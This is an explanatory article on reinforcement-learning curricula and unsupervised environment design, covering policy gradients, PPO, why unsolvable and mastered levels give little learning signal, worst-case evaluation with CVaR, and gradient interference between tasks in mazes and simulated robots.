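# Unsolvable and Uninformative Tasks in Reinforcement Learning, and the Curricula Meant to Avoid Them

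## What does it mean to train an agent on a distribution of environments?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. Researchers who want an agent to handle more than one situation seldom train it in a single environment. They write a simulator with adjustable parameters, such as the positions of walls or the friction of the ground, and draw new values for these parameters at random throughout training. When the ranges of values are wide, many of the resulting environments are impossible for any agent and many others are ones the agent has already mastered, and it learns little from either. Since 2020, research on unsupervised environment design (UED) has developed methods that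 choose training environments automatically and adapt the choice to the agent's progress. Researchers still dispute how much better the resulting agents handle new situations, and whether they pursue the goal their designers intended.

A simple example is a maze on a 13 by 13 grid, with walls on 60 cells and two of the remaining cells chosen as the start and the goal. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. It sees only a small patch of cells ahead of it, and it earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal before time runs out and 0 otherwise. Each choice of walls, start and goal makes one fully specified environment, called a level. The set of all levels is the level space, which has more than $10^{50}$ members even for a maze this small. In some levels walls cut the goal off from the start, and in others the goal is right next to the start.

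### How a policy learns

The agent acts according to its policy, written $\pi$: a function, nowadays almost always a neural network, that takes in what the agent has observed and gives out a probability for each action. One run through the maze, from the start until the goal or the time limit, is an episode. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

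$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's (2024) survey *Reinforcement Learning*, $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The agent therefore has a mild incentive to take the shorter route.

A return becomes available only when the episode ends. To judge single steps sooner, most of the algorithms in this field train a second network to predict returns. It approximates the value function, $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$, the return that the present policy earns on average from situation $s$. Successive predictions may disagree, and the temporal-difference error measures by how much:

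$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts 0.5 at a junction and 0.8 once the agent has stepped into the left-hand corridor. The agent has received no reward yet, so the error is 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.5, or about 0.29, which means the step went better than expected.

The advantage of an action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, makes the same idea exact. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A single temporal-difference error is a crude estimate of the advantage. Implementations commonly add the errors from later steps, multiplying the error $k$ steps ahead by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ so that more distant errors count less. Jiang (2023) explains in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that the estimate depends more on the value network, including its mistakes, when $\lambda$ is 0, and is noisier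 when $\lambda$ is 1 because it uses the rewards actually received.

Write $\phi$ for the weights of the policy network. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of $\phi$ raises the expected return fastest. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimator as

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\right]$$

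Training raises the probability of actions with a positive estimated advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If all the advantages are zero, the gradient is also zero.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that gives the paper its title, underlies most of the experiments on environment design. Simulation is expensive, and it is tempting to take several gradient steps on the same batch of episodes, but the steps can add up to a change that ruins the policy. PPO limits the change. It compares the new probability of each action with the old one, $\rho_t = \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, and maximizes the average of

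$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)$$

with $\epsilon$ at 0.2 or so. Once a good action has become 20% more probable than it was, the objective offers nothing for raising it further. Schulman and colleagues tried the objective with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. The unclipped one averaged −0.39, because on one task it left the policy far worse than random.

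In each round of training, PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps in many copies of the environment at once, makes several passes over the collected steps, and then discards them. The copies can be different levels drawn from a distribution. The maze experiments in *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) run 256 mazes in parallel for 256 steps each, or about 65,000 steps per round. Each gradient step averages over whichever levels its data came from.

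### From one maze to a distribution of mazes

A policy can solve a single maze by repeating a fixed sequence of turns, but the same sequence runs it into a wall in the next maze. Murphy distinguishes two easily confused kinds of generalization, across the states of one environment and across environments. Training on one maze gives the agent practice only in the first. The same problem is less visible in robotics, where a controller that has adapted to one simulated friction coefficient will encounter a different one on a real floor.

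In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) formally defined the many-environment setting as an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process. An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process consists of sets of states, actions and observations; a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state after each action; an observation function, which determines how much of the state the agent observes; a reward function; and a discount factor. The maze is partially observable because the agent sees only the cells ahead of it. Two corridors can look alike but require different turns, so the policy usually needs some memory.

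To this list Dennis and colleagues add one item, a set $\Theta$ of free parameters on which the transitions depend. Fixing them at some value $\theta$ gives back an ordinary environment, which is to say a level. In the maze, $\theta$ lists the cells with walls, the start and the goal. The definition also lets the parameters vary from one time step to the next, as when a simulator shoves a robot at random moments, though a maze stays as it is for the whole episode. The agent does not see $\theta$ and has to find out what kind of maze it is in by walking around. (Where the agent does see it, Jiang and Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, speak of a contextual Markov decision process. Murphy uses that name for the case in which the parameter is hidden.)

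The definition leaves open which levels to train on. Domain randomization (DR) is the simplest answer: draw $\theta$ from a fixed distribution $D$, usually a uniform one, whatever the agent can or cannot do. Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim D}\left[U(\pi, \theta)\right]$$

where $U(\pi,\theta)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ on level $\theta$. Dennis and colleagues connect the uniform version with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, by which someone who knows nothing about which case will arise should treat all cases as equally likely.

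The method is routine in robotics. *CoRe-MoE* (2026) trains humanoid robots to walk on varied terrain. It samples friction coefficients between 0.1 and 3.0, scales the gains of the joint controllers by up to 10% either way, perturbs the robot's velocity and adds noise to its depth images. However, it raises the difficulty of the terrain through ten levels as the robot earns more reward for keeping to its commanded speed, rather than setting the difficulty at random.

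An average over levels can hide failure on rare ones. Suppose that one random maze in 10,000 has long winding corridors. A policy that fails in all such mazes loses at most 0.0001 of its average return, so training provides little incentive to correct the failure. The example is realistic, since Dennis and colleagues point out that randomly placed obstacles seldom form walls, and that an agent trained among them fails in a labyrinth.

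A uniform distribution still depends on the designer's choice of parameters and ranges, and a distribution that is reasonable for one agent can be close to hopeless for another. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) built a terrain generator for simulated four-legged robots. They chose its ranges using one robot, W01-TEK, so that uniformly drawn terrains would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable. The best of their fourteen training methods solved 43% of these terrains on that robot. Although they scaled the terrain to each robot's size, the best method solved only 19% on a second robot, Go1, and no method exceeded 5% on three others.

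Unsupervised environment design (UED) replaces the fixed distribution with one that changes with the agent. Dennis and colleagues define a UED method as a function from the current policy to a distribution over parameter settings. Domain randomization is the special case whose output never changes. The designer supplies the parameters but not the distribution, which is why the method is called "unsupervised". In practice, a process called the teacher picks levels for the agent in training, called the student. The student trains on them for a while, and the teacher uses the results to pick the next ones. Many teachers select levels with high regret, which is the best return achievable on a level minus the student's return there. Others select levels with high learnability, which peaks when the student solves a level about half the time.

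### The test beds

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of simulators. Minigrid mazes are the standard choice, and the running example copies them. In the version that Rutherford and colleagues use, a maze has 60 walls and the agent's view is five cells wide. XLand-Minigrid keeps the grid but also varies the task, so each level has a goal and rules for what happens when the agent interacts with objects. The commonly used collection has three million such tasks.

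Jiang also uses environments that are less like mazes. Procgen is a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. In CarRacing, the agent steers a car around a generated track, using images of the screen as input. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged figure has to cross two-dimensional terrain with obstacles. The level parameters set the ranges from which the simulator samples each obstacle's attributes.

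Rutherford and colleagues' JaxNav is closer to real robotics. A wheeled robot with limited speed and acceleration uses laser range readings to navigate to a goal, either alone or among other robots. The maps are 11 meters square, with walls covering up to 60% of the area. Gilewicz and colleagues simulate five quadruped robot models on terrain with eight parameters, which control slope, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks. The policy gets no picture of the ground. An episode counts as a success if the robot never falls and ends at least a set distance from where it began.

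In Minigrid and JaxNav, researchers can use a path search to determine whether the goal is reachable, and so distinguish an unsolvable level from one that the current policy merely fails. There is no such simple check for a robot on rough ground. If every trained policy falls on a given slope, the slope may be impossible to cross, or the policies may all be poor.

### What counts as generalizing

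After training, researchers freeze the policy and test it on levels it was not trained on. This is called zero-shot evaluation. The choice of test levels matters as much as the training method.

The mildest test uses fresh levels from the distribution that domain randomization samples. If the policy does much better on its training levels than on fresh ones, it has memorized the training levels. Success rates on these tests need careful interpretation because the fresh levels can include unsolvable ones. If a tenth of random mazes have a sealed goal, a perfect policy scores 90%. For its main comparison, the quadruped study largely avoids this problem by shrinking every terrain feature to a quarter of its sampled size. Its percentages still can't be compared across robots. The team calculated that a robot that followed its commands perfectly, including turns, would cover the required distance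 on 95% of levels for the Barkour model but only 62% for the Spot model.

Held-out levels are a harder test because they are of kinds that training never or almost never produces. A spiral of corridors may well belong to the maze's level space, but uniform sampling will not produce one in any realistic number of draws. For CarRacing, the usual held-out levels are copies of Formula 1 tracks. For the quadrupeds, they are seven families of structured terrain, including staircases, trenches and waves. This test and the first can favor different training methods. On three of the five quadrupeds, the method with the highest success on random terrain was not the best on held-out terrain.

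Rutherford and colleagues object that designers choose held-out levels arbitrarily, and that such a set cannot test a central claim of UED, that its agents are robust to the worst solvable levels. The first objection has some merit, since each maze in a set of ten determines a tenth of the score. But they also grant, correctly, that these are the levels people care about.

Their own proposal is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of success, an adaptation of a measure that finance uses for extreme losses. They sample 10,000 random levels, all of them solvable, and run the policy for ten episodes on each. They then take the set $W_\alpha$ of the $\alpha$% of levels with the lowest success, run the policy on these once more, and report the average success rate of the second run:

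$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \frac{1}{|W_\alpha|} \sum_{\theta \in W_\alpha} p_\theta$$

with $p_\theta$ the success rate on level $\theta$. At $\alpha = 100$ this is the plain average, and as $\alpha$ falls it isolates the policy's weakest spots. Each method faces its own worst levels, so two methods with the same CVaR may fail in quite different places.

The second run keeps bad luck from distorting the measured success rate on the worst levels. Gilewicz and colleagues give the example of 2,000 levels, each with a true success rate of 50%. With four episodes per level, about one level in sixteen shows no success and another quarter show exactly one, by chance alone. The worst quarter of the levels then appears to have a success rate of 19%. To correct for this, they run every level in two independent passes, rank the levels on one pass and score them on the other, then swap the two.

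CVaR still measures performance only on levels drawn from the random distribution. A type of maze that turns up less than once in 10,000 draws will usually be missing from the sample, however badly the policy would do in it, so hand-designed levels are a better test of such mazes. CVaR also depends on the solvability check. Gilewicz and colleagues compute it over the worst quarter of their random terrains, where no path search can filter out the impossible ones, so a success rate of zero could be due to either the terrain or the policy.

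## Why do impossible and trivial tasks stall learning?

Training improves a policy on a level by making the actions from its better episodes more likely and those from its worse episodes less likely. If every episode ends the same way, there are no better or worse episodes to learn from. The mathematics is simplest when a level gives an undiscounted reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

### The signal from a single level

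Let $p$ be the probability that the present policy solves the level. The average return is then also $p$, and an accurate value network predicts $p$ at the start of the episode. Relative to this baseline, a success has an advantage of $1-p$ and a failure has an advantage of $-p$. The average advantage is zero, and its variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance peaks at 0.25 when the policy solves the level half the time. It falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 90% and to about 0.01 at 1%.

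The policy gradient contains the same factor. For each episode, let $z$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken, which is the direction in weight space that makes those actions more likely. The average of $z$ over all episodes is zero, because probabilities sum to 1 and raising some must lower others. Write $\bar z_{+}$ for its average over successful episodes and $\bar z_{-}$ for its average over failed ones. With $R$ as the return, the expected gradient is

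$$\mathbb{E}[(R-p)\,z] = p(1-p)\,(\bar z_{+} - \bar z_{-})$$

The bracketed term measures how differently the policy acts when it succeeds and when it fails. As long as this term stays bounded, the expected gradient goes to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. When $p$ is exactly 0 or 1, every advantage is zero, so the gradient from any finite batch is also zero.

Rutherford and colleagues call $p(1-p)$ the learnability of a level and interpret it as an expected improvement, with $p$ as the chance of a positive experience and $1-p$ as the room for improvement. The derivation shows only that a small $p(1-p)$ guarantees a small gradient. The gradient can still be small when $p(1-p)$ is large, because the bracketed term may be close to zero.

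Very hard levels are even less useful in practice than the formula suggests. At a success rate of 0.1%, ten episodes have only a 1% chance of including a success. In the other 99% of cases, all ten episodes fail, each with an advantage of −0.001.

With discounting, mastered levels still provide a little learning signal, because a policy that always reaches the goal can increase its return by getting there sooner. A maze with a sealed goal gives a return of zero at any discount factor.

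### A batch of 100 levels

Suppose a batch contains one episode on each of 100 levels. Fifty of the levels are unsolvable, and the policy always solves another 30. Of the remaining 20, it solves five half the time, five 20% of the time and ten 5% of the time. The values of $p(1-p)$ add up to about 2.5, compared with 25 if the policy solved all 100 levels half the time. The batch therefore carries about a tenth of the signal it could, and about half of that comes from just five levels. The batch contains 34 successes on average, but 30 of them are on levels the policy always solves.

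When only 20 of the 100 levels in a batch are useful, averaging over the batch divides their contribution to the gradient by 100 rather than by 20, which shortens the step. Optimizers that rescale the gradient can make up for this, but the gradient is still estimated from only 20 useful episodes, so it is noisy.

The waste is larger when counted in simulation steps. In a maze, an agent that cannot reach the goal wanders until time runs out, while an agent that has mastered the maze finishes quickly. Suppose the unsolvable levels take 250 steps each, the mastered ones 25, and the useful ones 150 on average. The unsolvable levels, which are half the batch, then use 77% of the steps, and the useful levels get 18%. The pattern can reverse with walking robots, since a robot that falls at the first obstacle ends its episode early.

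### Four kinds of level

Success rates alone do not reveal why a level teaches nothing. Four cases need separating:

| Level | Present success rate | $p(1-p)$ | Expected gradient | Could another policy do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Too hard for now | 0 or close to it | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Yes |
| Mastered | 1 or close to it | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Hardly |
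| Decided by chance | Any, for example 0.5 | Up to 0.25 | 0 | No |

The learnability score $p(1-p)$ is misleading when chance decides the outcome. If a coin toss determines success whatever the agent does, the success rate is 50% and learnability is at its maximum, but the policy cannot improve and the bracketed term in the formula is zero. Each episode still has an advantage of 0.5 or −0.5, so the level adds noise to the gradient.

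Hidden information can have a similar effect. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors and opening the wrong one ends the episode. The two possible layouts look the same but reward opposite choices, so their gradients cancel.

Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, raise a related objection to teachers that look for tasks of intermediate difficulty. A student's success rate on some tasks can stay in the middle range without improving, and such a teacher would keep returning to them.

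Unsolvable levels produce runs of failures, and so do levels that are only too hard for the current policy. A policy with a 0.1% success rate has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and it takes about 3,000 consecutive failures to rule out a success rate that high with 95% confidence. No number of failures by one policy can show that a level is unsolvable, because another policy might solve it.

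An agent can fail to learn a task even when the task is solvable, as a level called Car-Ramp shows. The level comes from *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of two-dimensional physics puzzles. The agent controls motors and thrusters and receives a reward of 1 for making a green shape touch a blue one. If the green shape touches a red one, the episode ends with a reward of −1. In Car-Ramp, a car must first back away from the goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained with PPO on this level alone for a billion steps never reached the goal. Another agent, trained on many random levels but never on Car-Ramp, solved it about 5% of the time, and did so reliably after a little further training. Matthews and colleagues stress that such cases were rare, occurring on 2 of their 74 hand-designed levels.

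Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the student's own record. In simple mazes, a path search is enough. Dennis and colleagues use a second agent, whose success proves that a level is solvable, though its failure does not prove that the level is impossible. A check that works for any task can be as hard as the task itself. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) combines grid levels with instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Testing whether an instruction is feasible requires a search through the different orders in which the agent could unlock doors, because opening one door may make a later step impossible.

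Trivial levels are easier to identify than unsolvable ones. Matthews and colleagues discard every random level that an agent solves without switching on a motor or thruster. They have no comparable filter for unsolvable levels because solvability in their physics puzzles is "largely intractable to determine".

### How common are such levels?

Where researchers can check solvability, the share of solvable tasks varies widely. Beukman, Cleghorn and James (2022) report the lowest figure in *Procedural Content Generation using Neuroevolution and Novelty Search*. They filled game levels with random tiles, and only 0.2% of the mazes had a path from the top left corner to the bottom right. In a simplified version of Super Mario Bros., 8% of random levels were solvable.

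Percolation theory, which studies when random open cells link up into long paths, probably explains why so many of the random mazes are unsolvable. On a large square grid, paths from one side to the other become common only when more than about 59% of the cells are open. A maze in which walls and open cells are equally likely is only about 50% open. The 13 by 13 maze with 60 walls is about 65% open, which should make far fewer of its layouts unsolvable.

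Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured solvability in five batches of 4,096 random pairs of instruction and level. When they drew the two independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, mostly because the levels lacked objects mentioned in the instructions. When they restricted instructions to objects present in the level, the share rose to 83.4%, which was enough for uniform sampling to match adaptive curricula. Some pairs remained impossible, for example because the key to a door was out of reach.

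There is no such percentage for the physics puzzles. Matthews and colleagues report that most random levels are trivial or unsolvable. They measured low average learnability in samples of 12,288 levels throughout training, but that measurement cannot be used to tell how many of the levels are impossible.

Some benchmarks include impossible or trivial tasks by design. *TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas et al., 2021) tests teachers on Stump Tracks, a version of BipedalWalker in which two parameters control the height and spacing of obstacles. One variant raises the maximum height until almost 80% of the tasks are infeasible. Another allows negative heights, so that half the tasks are new, trivial ones. These proportions are experimental settings, so they don't show how often the problem arises elsewhere.

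The shares of impossible and trivial tasks also depend on the agent's body. Portelas and colleagues trained three walkers on the same range of Stump Tracks. A large four-legged walker learned nearly all the test tracks even when its training tracks were random. For a two-legged walker with shortened legs, most of the range was infeasible, and even with the best teacher it mastered only a little over 20% of the test tracks.

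Wide level spaces are especially prone to unsolvable levels because one bad parameter can ruin a level. The version of BipedalWalker in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has eight parameters for features such as gaps, stumps, stairs and roughness. Suppose each of eight parameters has a 90% chance of taking a benign value, meaning one that leaves the level solvable, and that a single bad value makes the level impossible. If the parameters are independent, all eight are benign in

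$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

or 43% of levels. With 16 such parameters the share falls to 19%.

The share of levels free of bad values depends heavily on whether those values occur independently. It would be 90% if they always occurred together and only 20% if they never did. Parameters can also interact, so that one value is harmless or harmful depending on another. In a typical run on Stump Tracks, for example, the walker managed the highest stumps mainly when they were far apart or very close together. Some parameters never make a level harder. Portelas and colleagues built a second track generator with 12 parameters, two of which only change the color of the obstacles.

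Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that the share of solvable tasks tends to fall as the number of possible combinations grows. In Kinetix, large levels have up to 12 polygons and 6 joints, compared with 5 polygons and 1 joint in small ones. Matthews and colleagues suspect that the large levels are more often unsolvable, though they could not measure this.

### What the wasted samples cost

Portelas and colleagues increased the share of infeasible tracks by raising the maximum stump height from 3 to 4 and then 5. They trained the standard two-legged walker on random Stump Tracks for 20 million steps at each setting, and always tested it on tracks from the original range. Averaged over 32 runs per setting, the walker mastered 18.2%, 17.4% and 12.6% of the test tracks, respectively. The first drop is well within the noise, and the second is borderline ($p = 0.05$).

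Wasted samples alone could explain this decline. With a maximum height of 5, only 60% of the training tracks fall in the original range, so the walker gets 40% less practice on the kind of track used in the test. The experiment does not show whether the walker also learned something harmful from the extra tracks.

### What a policy can learn from an impossible level

The argument from $p(1-p)$ assumes that only success earns a reward. Many simulators use dense rewards, which arrive throughout the episode. BipedalWalker rewards forward movement, penalizes torque and subtracts 100 if the walker's head hits an obstacle. Returns differ between episodes even on an impossible track, so the gradient is not zero.

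If some stumps on a track are impassable, a walker's best policy may be to walk up to a stump and stop. Suppose clearing a stump earns another 200 points, falling loses 100 and stopping earns nothing more. Trying then raises the expected score only if the chance of success exceeds one third. A walker that clears half the passable stumps should keep trying when every stump is passable. But if half of all stumps are impassable and the walker cannot tell which, its overall chance falls to 25% and stopping becomes the better choice, even at stumps it could have cleared. The walker's range sensors would let it identify some of the impassable stumps, which would reduce this effect.

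Evidence from ordinary walking tasks shows that dense rewards can teach an agent to stand still. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, varied the bonus that a simulated walker receives at each time step for not having fallen. The walker learned to walk with a bonus of 1, but with a bonus of 5 it learned to balance and never stepped forward. With no bonus, it tended to fall forward. The terrain was passable throughout, so the experiment does not show that unsolvable levels cause agents to stand still.

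In Kinetix, after 5 billion steps of training on random large levels, the agent solved fewer of the large hand-designed levels than a policy that acted at random. One possible reason is that the agent learned to avoid risk. If the blue goal shape is out of reach but a red hazard is nearby, an agent can do well by keeping still. Matthews and colleagues did not test this explanation or separate the effect of unsolvable levels from that of difficult ones.

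Dense rewards can also make an impossible level useful. Kinetix gives a small reward for bringing the green shape closer to the blue one. Matthews and colleagues fixed the blue shape out of reach at the top of the level, so the best an agent could do was move directly beneath it. An agent trained on random medium-sized levels tended to do this, even when its body was randomly assembled. Practice on levels like these could plausibly teach an agent to steer, though here they were used only for testing.

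### Effects on the value network

One value network serves all levels, so if solvable and unsolvable levels look alike at the start, its best prediction there is an average over both. Suppose half the levels are unsolvable and the policy solves the others 60% of the time. The network then predicts 0.3 at the start of every level. A failure on an unsolvable level gets an advantage of −0.3 instead of zero, and a success on a solvable level gets 0.7 instead of 0.4. Averaged over all levels, the variance of the advantage rises from 0.12 to 0.21.

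When the advantage estimate uses full returns, this error adds noise but no bias. The negative advantages on an unsolvable level reduce the probability of whatever actions the policy took, and these changes cancel over many episodes. They may not cancel when the estimate relies on the network's predictions for later steps, as in most PPO implementations. It is unclear how much this slows learning, because none of these experiments isolates the effect. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates explain why some teachers choose unhelpful levels in their robot navigation task, where the agent sees little of its surroundings.

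PPO implementations often also add a small bonus for keeping the policy random, which encourages exploration and remains active on unsolvable levels. When all the advantages are zero, this bonus is the only term that still changes the policy directly, and it moves the policy toward choosing every action equally often. Matthews et al. and Furelos-Blanco et al. both use such a bonus, but neither team measured its effect on unsolvable levels.

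### Why mastered levels may still matter

Mastered levels give almost no gradient, but removing them from training can make the policy forget them. The same network weights handle every level, so an update that helps on one can reduce performance on another. When a mastered level's success rate drops from 100% to 90%, its learnability rises from 0 to 0.09 and the policy starts to relearn it, but only if the level is still in training. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) therefore advises mixing in easier tasks throughout training and returning to any task on which the student's score is falling.

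Portelas and colleagues found signs of such forgetting in a curriculum they designed by hand. It drew tracks from a narrow range of difficulty, starting with the easiest, and moved the range upward whenever the walker's average reward was high enough. For the first 10 million steps, the standard walker did better with this curriculum than with any other method, but then its performance fell quickly. The four-legged walker, which mastered nearly every test track with all the other methods, did significantly worse with this one. Portelas and colleagues conclude that the walkers forgot the simpler tracks.

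That conclusion is plausible, but the curriculum dropped the easy tracks and also, in a typical run, spent roughly the last third of training on tracks that the walker could not master. Both changes may have contributed to the decline. A control that kept some easy tracks alongside the hardest ones would help to separate their effects.

Matthews and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained an agent on small levels, then medium ones, then small ones again. Returning to small levels lowered its success on medium hand-designed levels. They did only one run, and they suggest that the cause could be either forgetting or a loss of the network's ability to learn. Romac and colleagues' "forgetting student" test simulates forgetting by resetting the network twice during training. It measures how well a teacher copes with a student that has lost its skills, but not how often ordinary training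 causes such a loss.

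## Do the gradients of different tasks get in each other's way?

Levels without a learning signal explain part of why training on a wide distribution is slow. Levels with plenty of signal may add to the problem if they push the shared network weights in incompatible directions. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the expected return on two tasks, where a task can be one level or a group of levels. The cosine similarity between them is

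$$\rho = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}$$

A small step along $g_1$ changes the return on task 2 in proportion to $g_1 \cdot g_2$. If $\rho$ is positive, practice on either task also improves the other. If it is zero, practice on one has no effect on the other. If it is negative, practice on one makes the other worse, which is called interference.

Interference is easy to confuse with noise. Suppose four unrelated tasks ($\rho = 0$ for every pair) each contribute 100 episodes to a batch. Averaging divides each task's gradient by four but only halves the random error, because the errors from all four tasks add up, though they partly cancel. Each task then has half the signal-to-noise ratio it would have in its own network, even though no task makes another worse on average. Larger batches reduce this noise but do not remove interference.

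Noise also makes interference hard to measure. If the error in each gradient estimate has nine times the squared length of the true gradient, a true cosine of −0.5 between two tasks' gradients is measured as about −0.05.

### Two tasks and one shared weight

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out what interference does in a problem small enough to solve exactly. The agent sees one of two contexts and picks one of two actions. It earns a reward of 1 if the number of the action matches the number of the context, and 0 otherwise. The policy has three weights: $w_1$ matters only in context 1, $w_2$ only in context 2, and $b$ is a bias toward action 1 in both. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the success rates are

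$$J_1 = \sigma(w_1 + b), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(w_2 - b)$$

Raising $b$ helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2. A near-perfect policy still exists, since large values of $w_1$ and $w_2$ outweigh any bias. Listing the weights in the order $(w_1, w_2, b)$, the gradients are

$$\nabla J_1 = u_1\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad \nabla J_2 = u_2\,(0, 1, -1), \qquad u_k = J_k(1-J_k)$$

The factor $u_k$ is the learnability $p(1-p)$ again. It scales each gradient without changing its direction, so the cosine is −1/2 whatever the policy.

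Training follows the sum of the two gradients. In the limit of small steps, each success rate changes at a speed equal to the dot product of its own gradient with that sum:

$$\dot J_1 = 2u_1^2 - u_1u_2, \qquad \dot J_2 = 2u_2^2 - u_1u_2$$

The first term is what a task gains from its own gradient, and the second is what it loses to the other task. Take a policy that succeeds half the time on task 1 and 10% of the time on task 2. Then $u_1 = 0.25$ and $u_2 = 0.09$, which gives

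$$\dot J_1 = 0.125 - 0.0225 \approx +0.10, \qquad \dot J_2 = 0.0162 - 0.0225 \approx -0.006$$

Performance on task 2, the weaker task, gets worse even though half of all training goes to it. If training continues from this point, its success rate falls to about 8% and starts to recover only when the success rate on task 1 has reached about 81%.

Schaul and colleagues use the term "winner-take-all" for a region where only one task improves. Here task 2 declines whenever $u_2$ is less than half of $u_1$. With task 1 at 50%, that happens when task 2 is below about 15% or above about 85%. A task at 95% therefore declines too, which is a small version of the forgetting that Portelas and colleagues suspected in their walkers.

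Learning stops completely at the four points where the policy either masters or always fails each task, because both gradients are zero there. The two points where it masters one task and always fails the other are saddle points. Training can drift toward one, slow down nearby and eventually move away. With task 1 at 99% and task 2 at 1%, total performance rises about 500 times more slowly than in the worked example, which looks like a plateau on a learning curve.

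This outcome is likely when the policy starts out poor at both tasks. When both success rates are close to zero, the policy is in a winner-take-all region if one rate is more than twice the other. Schaul and colleagues calculate that about 59% of starting points near zero lie in such a region, if the points are spread evenly over all directions.

Two comparisons show that interference is necessary for the plateaus but not sufficient. Without the shared bias, each context has its own weights and the winner-take-all regions disappear. With the shared bias but supervised learning in place of reinforcement learning, the cosine is still −1/2, but there are no plateaus. A supervised learner is given the correct action, so its signal is proportional to $1-J$ and is strongest on the task it does worst. At the point in the example, the supervised equations give +0.025 for task 1 and +0.117 for task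 2. A reinforcement learner has to sample the correct action before it can learn from it, so a task it rarely solves produces too little signal to counter the interference.

With eight contexts and eight actions, simulated learning curves typically flatten after the policy has learned about three tasks. It then learns the remaining tasks one at a time, and each plateau lasts exponentially longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest that the plateaus lengthen because performance on the last tasks has been declining for longest, or because it becomes harder to find a change that doesn't harm performance on any of the earlier tasks.

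It is unclear how far this applies to mazes, because every pair of tasks in the eight-task simulations interferes by design, whereas most mazes require some of the same skills, such as walking toward a visible goal. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that some large agents trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus.

In the model, an unsolvable level has $u = 0$, so it wastes samples but does not change the weights. Levels that the agent solves about half the time change the weights most, so they could cause the most trouble, and many curricula favor them. Schaul and colleagues warn that curricula based on recent learning progress amplify the winner-take-all effect. In the worked example, choosing the two tasks in proportion to $u$ makes task 2 decline almost four times as fast as choosing them equally often.

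### Splitting a varied environment into parts

Two years earlier, Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2017) had found in *Divide-and-Conquer Reinforcement Learning* that robots learned varied tasks much better when the work was divided among several policies. The variation in their tasks resembles a space of levels, because each episode starts with a different block position, target or staircase.

The method first samples 10,000 starting states and clusters them into four groups. It trains one copy of the policy on each group, with a penalty for acting differently from the other copies. Every 50 or 100 rounds, it trains a central network to imitate all four copies, then restarts the copies from that network. The underlying algorithm is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO. For comparison, Ghosh and colleagues trained a single policy with TRPO on all starting states, using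 the same total amount of data. The table gives average returns over five runs.

| Task | What varies | Single policy | Four policies, no penalty | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | Block position | 0.5 | 16.9 | 55.3 |
| Lob a block into a box | Box position | 23.5 | 32.3 | 41.3 |
| Catch a ball | Ball position and velocity | 6.6 | 40.2 | 48.9 |
| Walk to a goal on four legs | Direction of the goal | 23.7 | 138.8 | 146.3 |
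| Climb stairs on two legs | Height and length of steps | 563.7 | 1,087.0 | 1,137.6 |

The single policy succeeded in fewer than 10% of episodes on each of the three robot-arm tasks. It could learn to pick up the block only when the starting area shrank from a 30 cm square to a 4 cm square. It eventually learned the four-legged task, but needed 400 million samples, about ten times as many as the divided versions.

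Limited network capacity does not explain these failures. On the block-picking task, the merged network scored 55.3, almost as much as the four separate policies it imitated (56.6). One network can therefore represent a good policy for every starting state, but ordinary training did not find it. Because imitation is a form of supervised learning, merging also avoids the plateaus that Schaul and colleagues describe.

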